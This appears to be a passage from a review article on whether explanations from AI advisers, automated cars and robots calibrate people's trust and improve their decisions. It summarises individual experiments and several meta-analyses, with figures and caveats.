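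People were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and found that people's estimates were better in those cases. This suggests that models could help people by hedging when their internal confidence is low. But the researchers only filtered answers they had already collected, and did not test how new users would respond to such a model.

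Some errors were visible in the explanations that Kim and colleagues used. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this, and none of the explanations for right answers did. People agreed with 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction and 83.3 per cent of the other wrong answers.

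A contradiction meets both conditions well, since it appeared only in wrong answers and readers could spot it without looking anything up. But Kim and colleagues used contradictions that occurred naturally instead of assigning them at random, so people may have doubted those three answers for other reasons. People still agreed with the self-contradicting answers more than two-thirds of the time.

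### Evidence that people can check

Links to sources lowered agreement with Theta's wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with its right answers by about 6. Sources together with an explanation also raised agreement with right answers, but lowered agreement with wrong answers by only about 1 point. The links were genuine and mostly led to accurate information, so someone who followed them could often find out whether Theta was right.

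Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, although the theory implies that the benefit should come from people who do. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for people who had sources but did not open them and 19.5 per cent for people without sources. Only about a quarter of the responses with sources led to a click, so nearly half the gain over having no sources came from responses where nobody clicked. Seeing the links may have made people think more carefully, but people chose when to click, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

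People who opened a source spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes compared with 1.1), and most of those who opened one when Theta was wrong still gave the wrong answer.

An explanation can also discourage people from looking at the evidence. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent. On these figures, adding the explanation leads to more correct answers if the AI is right more than about 57 per cent of the time, and to fewer if it is right less often.

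In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on factual claims. They made the evidence easier to reach by letting participants open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. Participants said the documents were the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and however certain it was. Those who also had a written explanation used the documents less often, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak or flawed.

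In a small trial before the experiment, participants had unlimited time to decide whether a claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The documents made the task so easy that people had little use for advice, with or without an explanation. Warren and colleagues then added a five-minute time limit and asked participants to decide instead whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

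Evidence is easiest to check when it is already in front of the person. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with a choice of 16 AI agents. On one type of question, the human players agreed on an answer and then saw the answers of two AI team-mates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. They could keep their own answer, adopt one of the others or give a new one. Their first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Choosing the better of the two AI answers every time would have been right 77.6 per cent of the time.

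When an AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often. This fits the theory, because a player can check such a citation against the question in seconds. One team, for example, trusted the citation that came with a correct answer and dropped a different answer that another AI had backed with 95 per cent confidence. However, the agents wrote their own explanations, and Gor and colleagues did not vary them experimentally. Agents may cite clues more often on easy questions, or better agents may write better explanations.

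Players also responded to features that were poor guides to whether an answer was right. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations. Good predictors of a right answer included a language model's ratings of how coherent the explanation's reasoning was and how well it reflected an understanding of the question. Players, however, tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Grounding in evidence was the only feature that ranked high both as a predictor of right answers and as an influence on players' choices. If players are looking for quotations, an agent could persuade them by quoting irrelevant parts of the question.

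Teams also relied on explanations for fairly few answers. An experienced quiz player watched recordings of the matches and noted what the teams relied on. In 307 cases, a team changed its answer without simply adopting one that both AIs had given. Teams relied on their own knowledge in about three-quarters of these cases and on an AI's explanation in about a tenth. Their answers were correct about 91 per cent of the time when they relied on their own knowledge and 83 per cent when they relied on an explanation.

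### Misleading signals

Explanations can differ from case to case and still not show whether the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model that was given each car's photographs and specifications. The advice was right in 75 per cent of cases. Some people saw only the overall verdict, and others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. Half of each group also got written explanations.

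Acceptance of right advice rose from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent with explanations, and acceptance of wrong advice rose from 60.0 to 62.3 per cent. The formula for accuracy gives a gain of about 3 points, which matches the result Mishra and colleagues found. Both the increase for wrong advice and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance, so the result does not establish that explanations helped people spot errors. Accuracy would still have risen by more than 2 points if acceptance of wrong advice had increased as much as acceptance of right advice.

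The explanations described how the model reached its verdict but gave people no new facts about the car. Someone who read that the paintwork looked well kept could already see this in the photographs, and still had to work out what the car was worth. The group that saw the most information decided correctly 66.9 per cent of the time, less than the 75 per cent they would have scored by always accepting the advice.

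The separate verdicts had a larger and stranger effect. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the overall advice was equally reliable whether the two verdicts agreed or not, but people still took agreement as confirmation. When people could see that the verdicts agreed, they accepted more of the right advice (80.0 per cent, up from 70.8) and rejected less of the wrong advice (25.0 per cent, down from 37.5). Seeing that the verdicts disagreed made almost no difference. Both verdicts came from the same model, so even if their agreement had been informative, it would have been weaker support than agreement between two independent opinions.

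The participants seem to have found a check that took no effort and assumed that it worked. The theory that people skip checks that take too much effort doesn't explain why they would trust an easy check that exposes no errors, unless they cannot tell which checks are any good. Nobody told the participants whether their decisions were right, so they had no chance to learn that agreement didn't show a decision was right.

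In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested an equally simple signal, a confidence label that was sometimes accurate and sometimes misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label was accurate on eight puzzles, meaning high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven it was the wrong way round, and on five it was medium.

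The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was accurate and by 2 points when the label was reversed. The labels were equally quick to read in both sets of puzzles, so the effort of checking can't explain the difference. This suggests that a signal has to be both quick to read and accurate to improve decisions. However, the puzzles differed between the two sets and came in a fixed order, so they may explain part of the difference.

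Misleading labels caused both kinds of error. People who started with the right answer were more likely to give it up for a wrong one labeled high confidence, and those who started with a wrong answer often kept it when the AI's right answer was labeled low confidence. The labels were not explanations, but the results of Steyvers and colleagues on wording suggest that an explanation that sounds confident could have the same effect.

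### Spotting an error without being able to correct it

People may learn when to doubt an AI and still not make better decisions. When Zhang and colleagues showed people the AI's confidence in each prediction, they relied on it more when it was more likely to be right, but their final decisions were no more accurate. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. They were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so even when they had good reason to doubt its prediction, their own was less likely to be right.

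Steyvers and colleagues found something similar with multiple-choice questions, most of which their participants did not know enough to answer. When participants rejected the model's answer and chose another, they were right 33 per cent of the time. The model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions, so overruling it slightly reduced accuracy on average.

For these cases, the account based on the effort of checking needs a third condition, that the person has a better option than accepting the advice. In a maze, people who see that a route is blocked can look for another exit. The quiz players also had knowledge that the AIs lacked, which may be why they gained so much from working with them. A person without such knowledge could still benefit from doubting the AI if they could ask an expert or postpone the decision, but most of these experiments require an immediate answer. The experiment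 by Warren and colleagues is an exception, since it let people ask for more research.

Explanations can also distract people from the case they are judging. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a model reached its predictions were sometimes less likely to notice its large errors. Following an explanation may leave people with less attention for unusual details, such as a flat having three bathrooms but only one bedroom. The argument about the effort of using explanations doesn't account for what people miss while following them.

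### Deciding whether to let an AI act

In all these results people saw the AI's answer before they decided, but with an autonomous system people often have to decide beforehand whether to let it act. Zhang and colleagues included a version of this choice. Half of their 72 participants had to decide whether to hand each case to the AI without seeing its prediction. Confidence figures worked as well for them as for the others, and they handed over more cases when the AI's confidence was high. The nine people who got explanations were all shown the predictions, because they could have worked them out from the bar chart anyway.

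In a more realistic version of the quiz tournament, an AI team-mate could buzz in and answer some questions without asking anyone, and a wrong answer could lose the team points and its chance to answer. Teams could mute an AI before a question, without knowing what it would have said. They judged the AIs mostly by how accurate they had recently been, and muted them more on subjects where AIs did badly, such as music. Eight of the nine teams scored more on average than they would have if they had left their AIs on, and those eight got 79 per cent of the gain that perfect foresight would have given them.

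Their timing was poor, however. Gor and colleagues estimated that 73 per cent of the muting decisions came too late, after the AI might already have lost the team points. Another 18 per cent came too early, by almost ten questions on average. A team could learn from an AI's record that it was unreliable, but usually only after the AI had made some mistakes.

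## Experiments with robots and automated vehicles

People who get advice from an AI can usually take a minute to decide, and nothing happens until they do. An automated car brakes or merges whether or not the people inside understand why. Those who can intervene may have only a second or two to do so, and a mistake can injure someone. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes passengers, who have no part in the driving, from auxiliary drivers, who can step in. An explanation can help an auxiliary driver decide whether to take over, but a passenger can mostly use it to decide whether to ride again.

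Timing therefore matters more than it does with advice. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) sorts explanations by whether they come before, during or after an action. In one example, from an experiment by Zhu and Williams (2020), a robot announces that it will collect red resources because its human partner is running low on them. Zhu and Williams reported a positive relationship between such advance explanations and trust. An advance explanation also gives the partner a chance to object. An explanation given while a car is braking may leave no time for even an easy check.

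### When a car should speak

In *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 survey respondents believed they would trust an automated car significantly more if it could explain its actions. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested how trust changed when a car spoke more or less often. Their 41 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and rode as passengers in a simulated self-driving car while watching the road, using a phone intermittently, or watching a video on the phone.

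Each participant experienced six kinds of event under two policies for when the car spoke. Under one policy, it spoke at the start of every event. Under the other, it spoke immediately about an emergency vehicle, waited 20 seconds before mentioning a blocked drop-off point or a later arrival time, and said nothing about a pedestrian crossing, a work zone or a slight slowdown.

When the car spoke selectively instead of always, ratings of interruption fell from 3.71 to 2.14 out of 7, but ratings of usefulness also fell, from 4.51 to 3.71. Average trust barely changed, from 4.95 to 4.96, though with 41 people the true difference could be almost half a point in either direction.

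Although the averages were equal, responses differed between events and between people. For the slowdown, trust was 4.98 when the car stayed silent and 4.29 when it announced the event. For the pedestrian, trust was 4.63 with silence and 5.29 with an announcement. Neither difference was statistically reliable alone, though the effect of the policy did vary with the importance of the event. People who already trusted automated cars rated the quieter policy more favourably. One participant said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". A passenger who can see the pedestrian can use an announcement to check quickly whether the car has detected them too.

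The trust question, however, was about the car's decision to speak or stay silent, and the car never made a driving error. The experiment therefore cannot show whether announcements help passengers notice when a car has missed something.

In a driving simulator study, Koo and colleagues (2015) compared messages about how the car was acting, such as "the car is braking", with messages about why, such as "obstacle ahead". According to a summary in *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), people drove more safely when they got both kinds of message but preferred to hear only the reason.

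### When the car's explanation is wrong

Kaufman and colleagues also tested how people respond to bad explanations from a car that drives well. They showed 232 people short simulated videos in which the car always drove correctly. Each person saw nine scenes three times, with a different explanation each time. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian. The accurate explanation gave the pedestrian as the reason, another gave a cyclist, and a third gave a cyclist and also said that the car was merging right.

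| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car, not take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |

Confidence in the driving fell by almost half, even though the driving was identical. Whether that is a failure of calibration depends on where the error came from. If the explanation was faithful, the car had mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist, and passengers would be right to worry about what else it might misidentify. If a separate program wrote the explanation, the car may have identified the pedestrian correctly, and the loss of confidence would be undeserved. Passengers can't tell which of these happened. Sanneman and Shah suggested that robots should report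 how well they explain their decisions as well as how well they do their tasks, which would help here.

When a message described the wrong action, people's confidence was about half a point lower if that action would have caused a crash.

Participants could check the explanations just by looking at the road, so they probably noticed these errors more easily than users of AI advice do. Seeing the same scene with three different explanations must have made the errors even more obvious. Every version included an explanation, so the experiment shows that wrong explanations are worse than accurate ones, but not that accurate ones are better than none. The choice to rely on the car was also hypothetical.

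### Repairing trust after a robot's error

Explanations given after a failure are usually meant to restore trust. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each solved six shape puzzles with a real one-armed robot that was made to fail in three. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding it. Afterwards it said nothing, apologised and said something might have gone wrong, or apologised and named the fault. When it named a misplaced piece or a failed grip, it also corrected the mistake.

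Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure. After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, people trusted the robot more if it admitted the problem than if it said nothing. They did not trust it detectably more when it explained the specific problem and fixed it than when it gave only a vague admission. After the robot froze, none of its responses made a clear difference to trust.

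Earlier results conflict. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by LeMasurier and colleagues in which specific explanations worked better than general acknowledgements. They also cite one by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) describes the evidence on apologies, denials and promises as mixed.

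Restoring trust in a robot is only good if the robot deserves it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 16 people who each managed 60 deliveries by simulated hospital robots. For each delivery, participants could send a robot alone or steer it themselves. Robots sent alone succeeded 75 per cent of the time. After a failure, the robot gave a short or long explanation, apologised and made a promise, or denied that it was at fault.

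The researchers fitted a statistical model in which each person's trust was either high or low. When trust was high before a failure, it stayed high 88 per cent of the time after a denial, 83 per cent after a short explanation, 74 per cent after a long one and 67 per cent after an apology with a promise. When trust was low, a long explanation restored it 10 per cent of the time and an apology with a promise 4 per cent, while a denial or a short explanation never did. A successful delivery restored it 21 per cent of the time. These estimates are rough because the study had only 16 participants.

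The scoring rules suggest that high trust was a mistake in this task. A successful delivery by a robot alone earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot earned 30. Sending the robot alone therefore earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than half as much as steering. It would have earned more than steering only if the robots had succeeded more than about 87 per cent of the time. Yet people with high trust sent the robot alone on all the simple deliveries and 91 per cent of the complex ones. Steering took effort that was not counted in the score, which may justify some of the decisions to send the robot alone.

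If only points are counted, the denials that best preserved trust also kept people making a poor choice. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against false denials, but reassuring explanations can mislead in the same way. One long explanation said that a staff member had cleaned a smudged camera, so the mistake would not happen again, but the failure rate stayed at one in four.

A robot can also lose trust that it deserves. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that once declined to help because it was getting someone else out of the building. Players couldn't see the rescue. Half got the message "I'm busy", and the other half got the real reason.

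Trust fell sharply in both groups, from 8.11 to 4.26 out of 10 without the reason and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it. By the end of the game it had recovered to 6.21 without the reason and 7.89 with it. The explanation seems to have helped people regain trust in a robot that had done nothing wrong, though it did little to reduce the initial drop. Results from a longer questionnaire support this less strongly. Between the start and end of the experiment, scores fell nearly as much with the reason (5.79 points) as without it (6.35 points).

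Robots can also regain trust by working properly. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* by Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and after each one they bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. After a failure, later successes restored the robot's perceived reliability without any apology or explanation. A success is also better evidence than an apology that the robot will work next time.

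### Explanations that expose a fault

Explanations can improve trust calibration more if people get them before acting on what a robot has told them. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested this with 140 people in an online simulation. Each person searched eight buildings in each of three missions, with a robot that scanned every building first and declared it safe or dangerous. The person then chose whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without it killed their character, and they had to restart the mission.

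Some people worked with a robot that was always right. Others had one with a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. The robot gave only its verdict, or added either its confidence or a report of what each sensor had detected. The results for the faulty robot were:

| | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
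| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

People made better decisions with either addition, although their trust scores alone look worrying, because they trusted the faulty robot almost as much as others trusted the perfect robot without explanations (6.39). The table allows a rough estimate of how their decisions improved.

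People in the verdict-only group followed about 78 per cent of the faulty robot's right advice and 57 per cent of its wrong advice. These rates are calculated from the group's overall results and the robot's error rate, which was about 16.7 per cent. If *a* is the percentage of all decisions in which people followed right advice, and *b* the percentage in which they followed wrong advice, then *a* + *b* is the percentage of decisions that followed the robot, and *a* + (16.7 − *b*) is the percentage that were correct. Solving for this group gives *a* = 64.7 and *b* = 9.5.

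By the same calculation, people who saw the robot's confidence accepted 96 per cent of its right advice and 28 per cent of its wrong advice, and those who saw sensor reports accepted 91 and 34 per cent. Both groups accepted more of the right advice and much less of the wrong advice, as we would expect from Winikoff's argument. These estimates assume that the robot made errors at the same rate for every group, and each group had only 18 to 31 people.

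The conditions were unusually favourable. When the camera missed a gunman, the other sensors could still pick up signs of danger, so the robot reported lower confidence or an unfriendly conversation picked up by its microphone. People could read this in seconds and put on the gear if in doubt. They also found out in each building whether the robot had been right, so they could learn which warning signs to take seriously. With the perfect robot, the additions made no significant difference.

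People who saw only a confidence figure did at least as well as those who saw sensor reports, so giving reasons may not have been necessary. Both groups felt they understood the robot's decisions about equally well, although the figure contained no information about how the robot made them. Wang and colleagues point out that only the sensor reports could help someone discover that the camera needed repair.

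Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) measured understanding with a prediction test in *A tale of two explanations*. They divided 150 people into five groups and showed them two videos of a robot trying to open a medicine bottle, one successful and one not. One group saw a live diagram of the robot's planned steps, a second saw a live display of the forces on its gripper, and a third saw both. A fourth read a summary afterwards of why the robot had succeeded or failed, and the fifth got no explanation. Everyone then rated their trust in the robot's ability and predicted its next actions in a new video without explanations.

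The diagram of steps increased trust and made predictions more accurate, with or without the force display. The force display alone had no clear effect on either. The written summary improved predictions but not trust, so people can understand a robot better without trusting it more.

The explanations that increased trust did not match what the robot needed to open bottles. It opened them most reliably when it combined its plan with its sense of touch, and for the bottle with the most complex lock, touch alone worked better than the plan alone. A designer who chose explanations by their effect on trust would show the robot's steps and leave out the forces it felt, even though those forces might be the first sign of a bad grip. Every group had seen the same success and the same failure, so the extra trust was not better calibrated.

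### Danger and routine use

None of these experiments put participants in physical danger, and only some included a system that failed.

| Experiment | What it measured | Did the system fail? | What participants faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamid and colleagues | Trust in the decision to speak | No | A virtual ride |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Stated trust and reliance | Only its explanations | Videos of simulated driving |
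| Tabatabaei and colleagues | Trust | Yes | Harmless errors by a real robot |
| Mangalindan and colleagues | Trust and reliance | Yes | Lost points |
| Webb and colleagues | Trust | No, but it refused to help | A computer game |
| Violette and colleagues | Bets on the robot | Yes, in most groups | Bets of money |
| Wang and colleagues | Trust, reliance and self-rated understanding | Yes, in half the groups | Simulated death and lost time |
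| Edmonds and colleagues | Trust and prediction | Yes, in one of two videos | Videos of a real robot |

An experiment by Robinette and colleagues (2016) suggests that real danger does not make people more careful than they are in a simulator. A robot guided 26 people to a room in a real building, and then smoke appeared and a fire alarm sounded. The emergency was staged, but it was much more convincing than one on a screen. All 26 followed the robot when it led the way to an exit, although half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The robot had not explained its route, so people can overtrust a robot without any persuasive explanation.

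Short sessions are a separate problem because the effect of an explanation may wear off. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* by Rosenthal and Carter (2020), people who had received an explanation initially differed from those who had received none, but the difference disappeared after several trials. The researchers also detected changes in trust from how participants divided their attention between two tasks, but participants' survey answers did not reflect these changes.

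Experimenters also have to fit failures into sessions of an hour or less, whereas the owner of a reliable automated car may make hundreds of uneventful trips before anything goes wrong. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) says the most important case is a person who has come to overtrust a robot after many routine handovers, which single-session studies cannot observe. The robot's parts may be wearing out while that person's confidence grows. To find out whether explanations still help by then, researchers would have to follow the same people over repeated use and record what they do when the robot fails.

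## What the studies show when pooled

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. The researcher searches for every study that meets set criteria, converts the results to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. For outcomes such as the share of correct decisions, the usual scale is Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far individuals differ from their group's average). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average describes only the outcome the researcher chose to pool, so trust and decision accuracy need separate estimates.

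### Trust scores

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. They call this "moderate" in the abstract and "weak" in the body. "Weak" seems the better word, since a correlation of that size means explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

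The narrow interval applies only to the average correlation. About 78 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. If the studies were about equally precise, these figures imply that the true correlation in most of them lies between 0 and 0.4. So the link between explanations and trust is noticeable in some settings and almost absent in others.

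Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used qualitative methods such as interviews. A correlation between explanations and trust scores cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because it leaves out how reliable each system was. Suppose researchers test an explanation on two systems, one that is right 95 per cent of the time and another that is right 60 per cent. If the explanation raises trust in both by one point, the correlation is positive, although people are no better at telling the two systems apart. A different explanation might raise trust in the more reliable system by one point and lower trust in the other by the same amount. Winikoff hoped explanations would work this way, but the two changes cancel out and the correlation is zero.

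The result therefore supports the explainability-trust hypothesis, at least weakly, and leaves Winikoff's claim about appropriate trust untested.

### Accuracy with and without explanations

In the first meta-analysis of decisions, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues narrowed 393 articles to nine that reported enough detail on comparable tasks. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help (*g* = 0.59). But the difference between them and people who had the same kind of advice without explanations was only 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30.

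The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study would probably fall, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. On this evidence, explanations might do considerable good or considerable harm in any particular case.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles that tested decisions with right or wrong answers ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). People performed better with advice and explanations than with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. Compared with advice alone, adding explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16, based on 7,706 participants. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these effects would raise average accuracy by about 8 points and 1.4 points, respectively.

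The two analyses agree closely, but they are not independent, because Haag included some of the same studies. They also distinguished advice from explanation differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted some confidence scores as explanations, while Haag's "advice alone" groups included some people who saw a confidence score. Since confidence scores can help people decide when to rely on an AI, the explanations in Haag's studies may have added less.

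Even the average effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for problems such as unclear random assignment and selective reporting, and found that studies with a higher risk reported larger benefits from explanations. The effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

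The kind of explanation made no clear difference. Haag compared explanations that show which inputs mattered (0.11), explanations by example (0.07) and counterfactual explanations, which show what change to the input would have changed the answer (−0.02). These differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that the effect depends on how well an explanation suits the task. That would be consistent with the maze experiments, where explanations helped most when they saved people work. But too few studies reported enough about such factors for Haag to test this.

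Haag's data suggest that most of the explanations tested had similarly small effects. They give only limited support to the idea that the average is near zero because large benefits in some studies offset large harms in others. After Haag removed the five most extreme of 68 comparisons, the average hardly changed (0.10), and the share of variation that chance could not explain fell from 50 to 15 per cent. This is not conclusive, because removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike.

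*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more recent experiment that fits the pattern. People were right 37.0 per cent of the time on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing its explanation.

### People and AI together

Another way to judge an explanation is by whether it helps a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this synergy. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

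Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. The AI helped, but people would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across all the studies they pooled. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

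Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference to synergy or to the improvement over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers may wish to give both less attention. That advice seems premature for explanations. The experiments that included explanations differed from those that did not in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and so much variation would make a modest effect hard to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues also suspected that explanations work better with some kinds of AI than others, but had too few studies to check. Haag's estimate is better evidence of whether explanations help, because it comes from comparisons within experiments, where the main difference between groups was the explanation.

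Almost none of those experiments used generative AI. To keep up with newer work, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents find new papers, extract their results and update the averages. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, and the overall results had barely changed. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

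The improvement over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments. They tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the AI systems that gave explanations may differ from the others in ways that affect performance more. The comparison is also with people who had no AI, so it doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's answer. They reported no similar link between explanations and synergy.

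### Learning whether the AI was right

People can learn which explanations to believe if they find out afterwards whether the AI was right, which is called outcome feedback. Without it, they have to guess which signs matter and may guess badly, as participants in the used-car experiment did.

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) recorded which experiments in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis gave people outcome feedback. Only ten did, nearly always after every case. They then estimated synergy with and without feedback, separately for experiments with and without explanations.

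| Synergy (*g*, with 95% interval) | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |
| Explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When they had both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, though the interval included zero. Among experiments with explanations, the data were about 21 times more likely if feedback was linked to synergy than if it was not, which is usually considered strong evidence. Experiments without explanations showed no sign of a link. Berger and colleagues concluded that explanations increase synergy only when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is.

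That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The figure of 21 means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but none of the experiments assigned some people to get feedback and others to get none. Experiments with feedback may have had easier tasks, more motivated participants or an AI whose errors were easier to spot. Berger and colleagues checked the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the pattern held. They could not adjust for unrecorded factors, and they call their re-analysis "by no means definitive".

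There are also few results to draw on. Only 24 came from experiments with both explanations and feedback, compared with 148 with explanations alone, and those 24 came from five papers at most. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, the tasks were about equally hard for people and the AI, which makes synergy easier to achieve. Explanations still increased overreliance there, despite the feedback. Another, by Alufaisan and colleagues, included the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues found the most harm from adding explanations to AI advice. So feedback does not guarantee that explanations will help.

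In an experiment reported in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), greater transparency helped people use an automated aid more accurately. Feedback on how well calibrated their trust was did not help, and it did not add to the benefit of transparency.

Still, it is plausible that people need to learn from outcomes, and most researchers have not given them the chance. Berger and colleagues cite a survey by Lai and colleagues in which only 6 of 124 studies of decisions with AI provided outcome feedback. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals. A typical experiment in the collection lasted 30 cases. If the AI is wrong in a quarter of them, a participant who gets feedback sees only seven or eight errors from which to learn what a bad explanation looks like. Most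 researchers also reported only average performance, which mixes people's early mistakes with whatever they learned later.

The owner of an automated car that fails once in 10,000 trips may never see a failure, and so would have no failures to learn from, even with perfect feedback. Training in a simulator might give people that experience, because designers can make failures common there.

In 368 of Berger and colleagues' 370 results, the AI offered one or more solutions and left the decision to the person. In the other two, it acted unless the person vetoed it, which is much closer to how an autonomous system works. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies of automation transparency and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. With only ten studies, it may have no effect or one too small to detect.

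### More trust without much better decisions

The six main analyses used different outcomes and comparisons, so their numbers do not measure the same thing.

| Analysis | Outcome | Studies | Effect | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atf and Lewis | Trust | 90 studies | Correlation of 0.20 with explainability | Whether the system deserved the trust |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Accuracy, compared with AI advice alone | 9 articles | *g* = 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | Whether there is a small benefit or harm |
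| Haag | Accuracy, compared with AI advice alone | 27 articles | *g* = 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | Whether people got better at spotting wrong advice |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Performance, compared with people alone and with the better of person and AI | 106 experiments | No significant difference with explanations | What explanations add to the same AI on the same task |
| Berger and colleagues | Performance, compared with the better of person and AI | 74 papers, 10 with feedback | With explanations, *g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without | Whether feedback caused the difference |
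| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Performance, compared with people alone | 420 papers | Larger gains with explanations | Whether the explanation or the answer helped |

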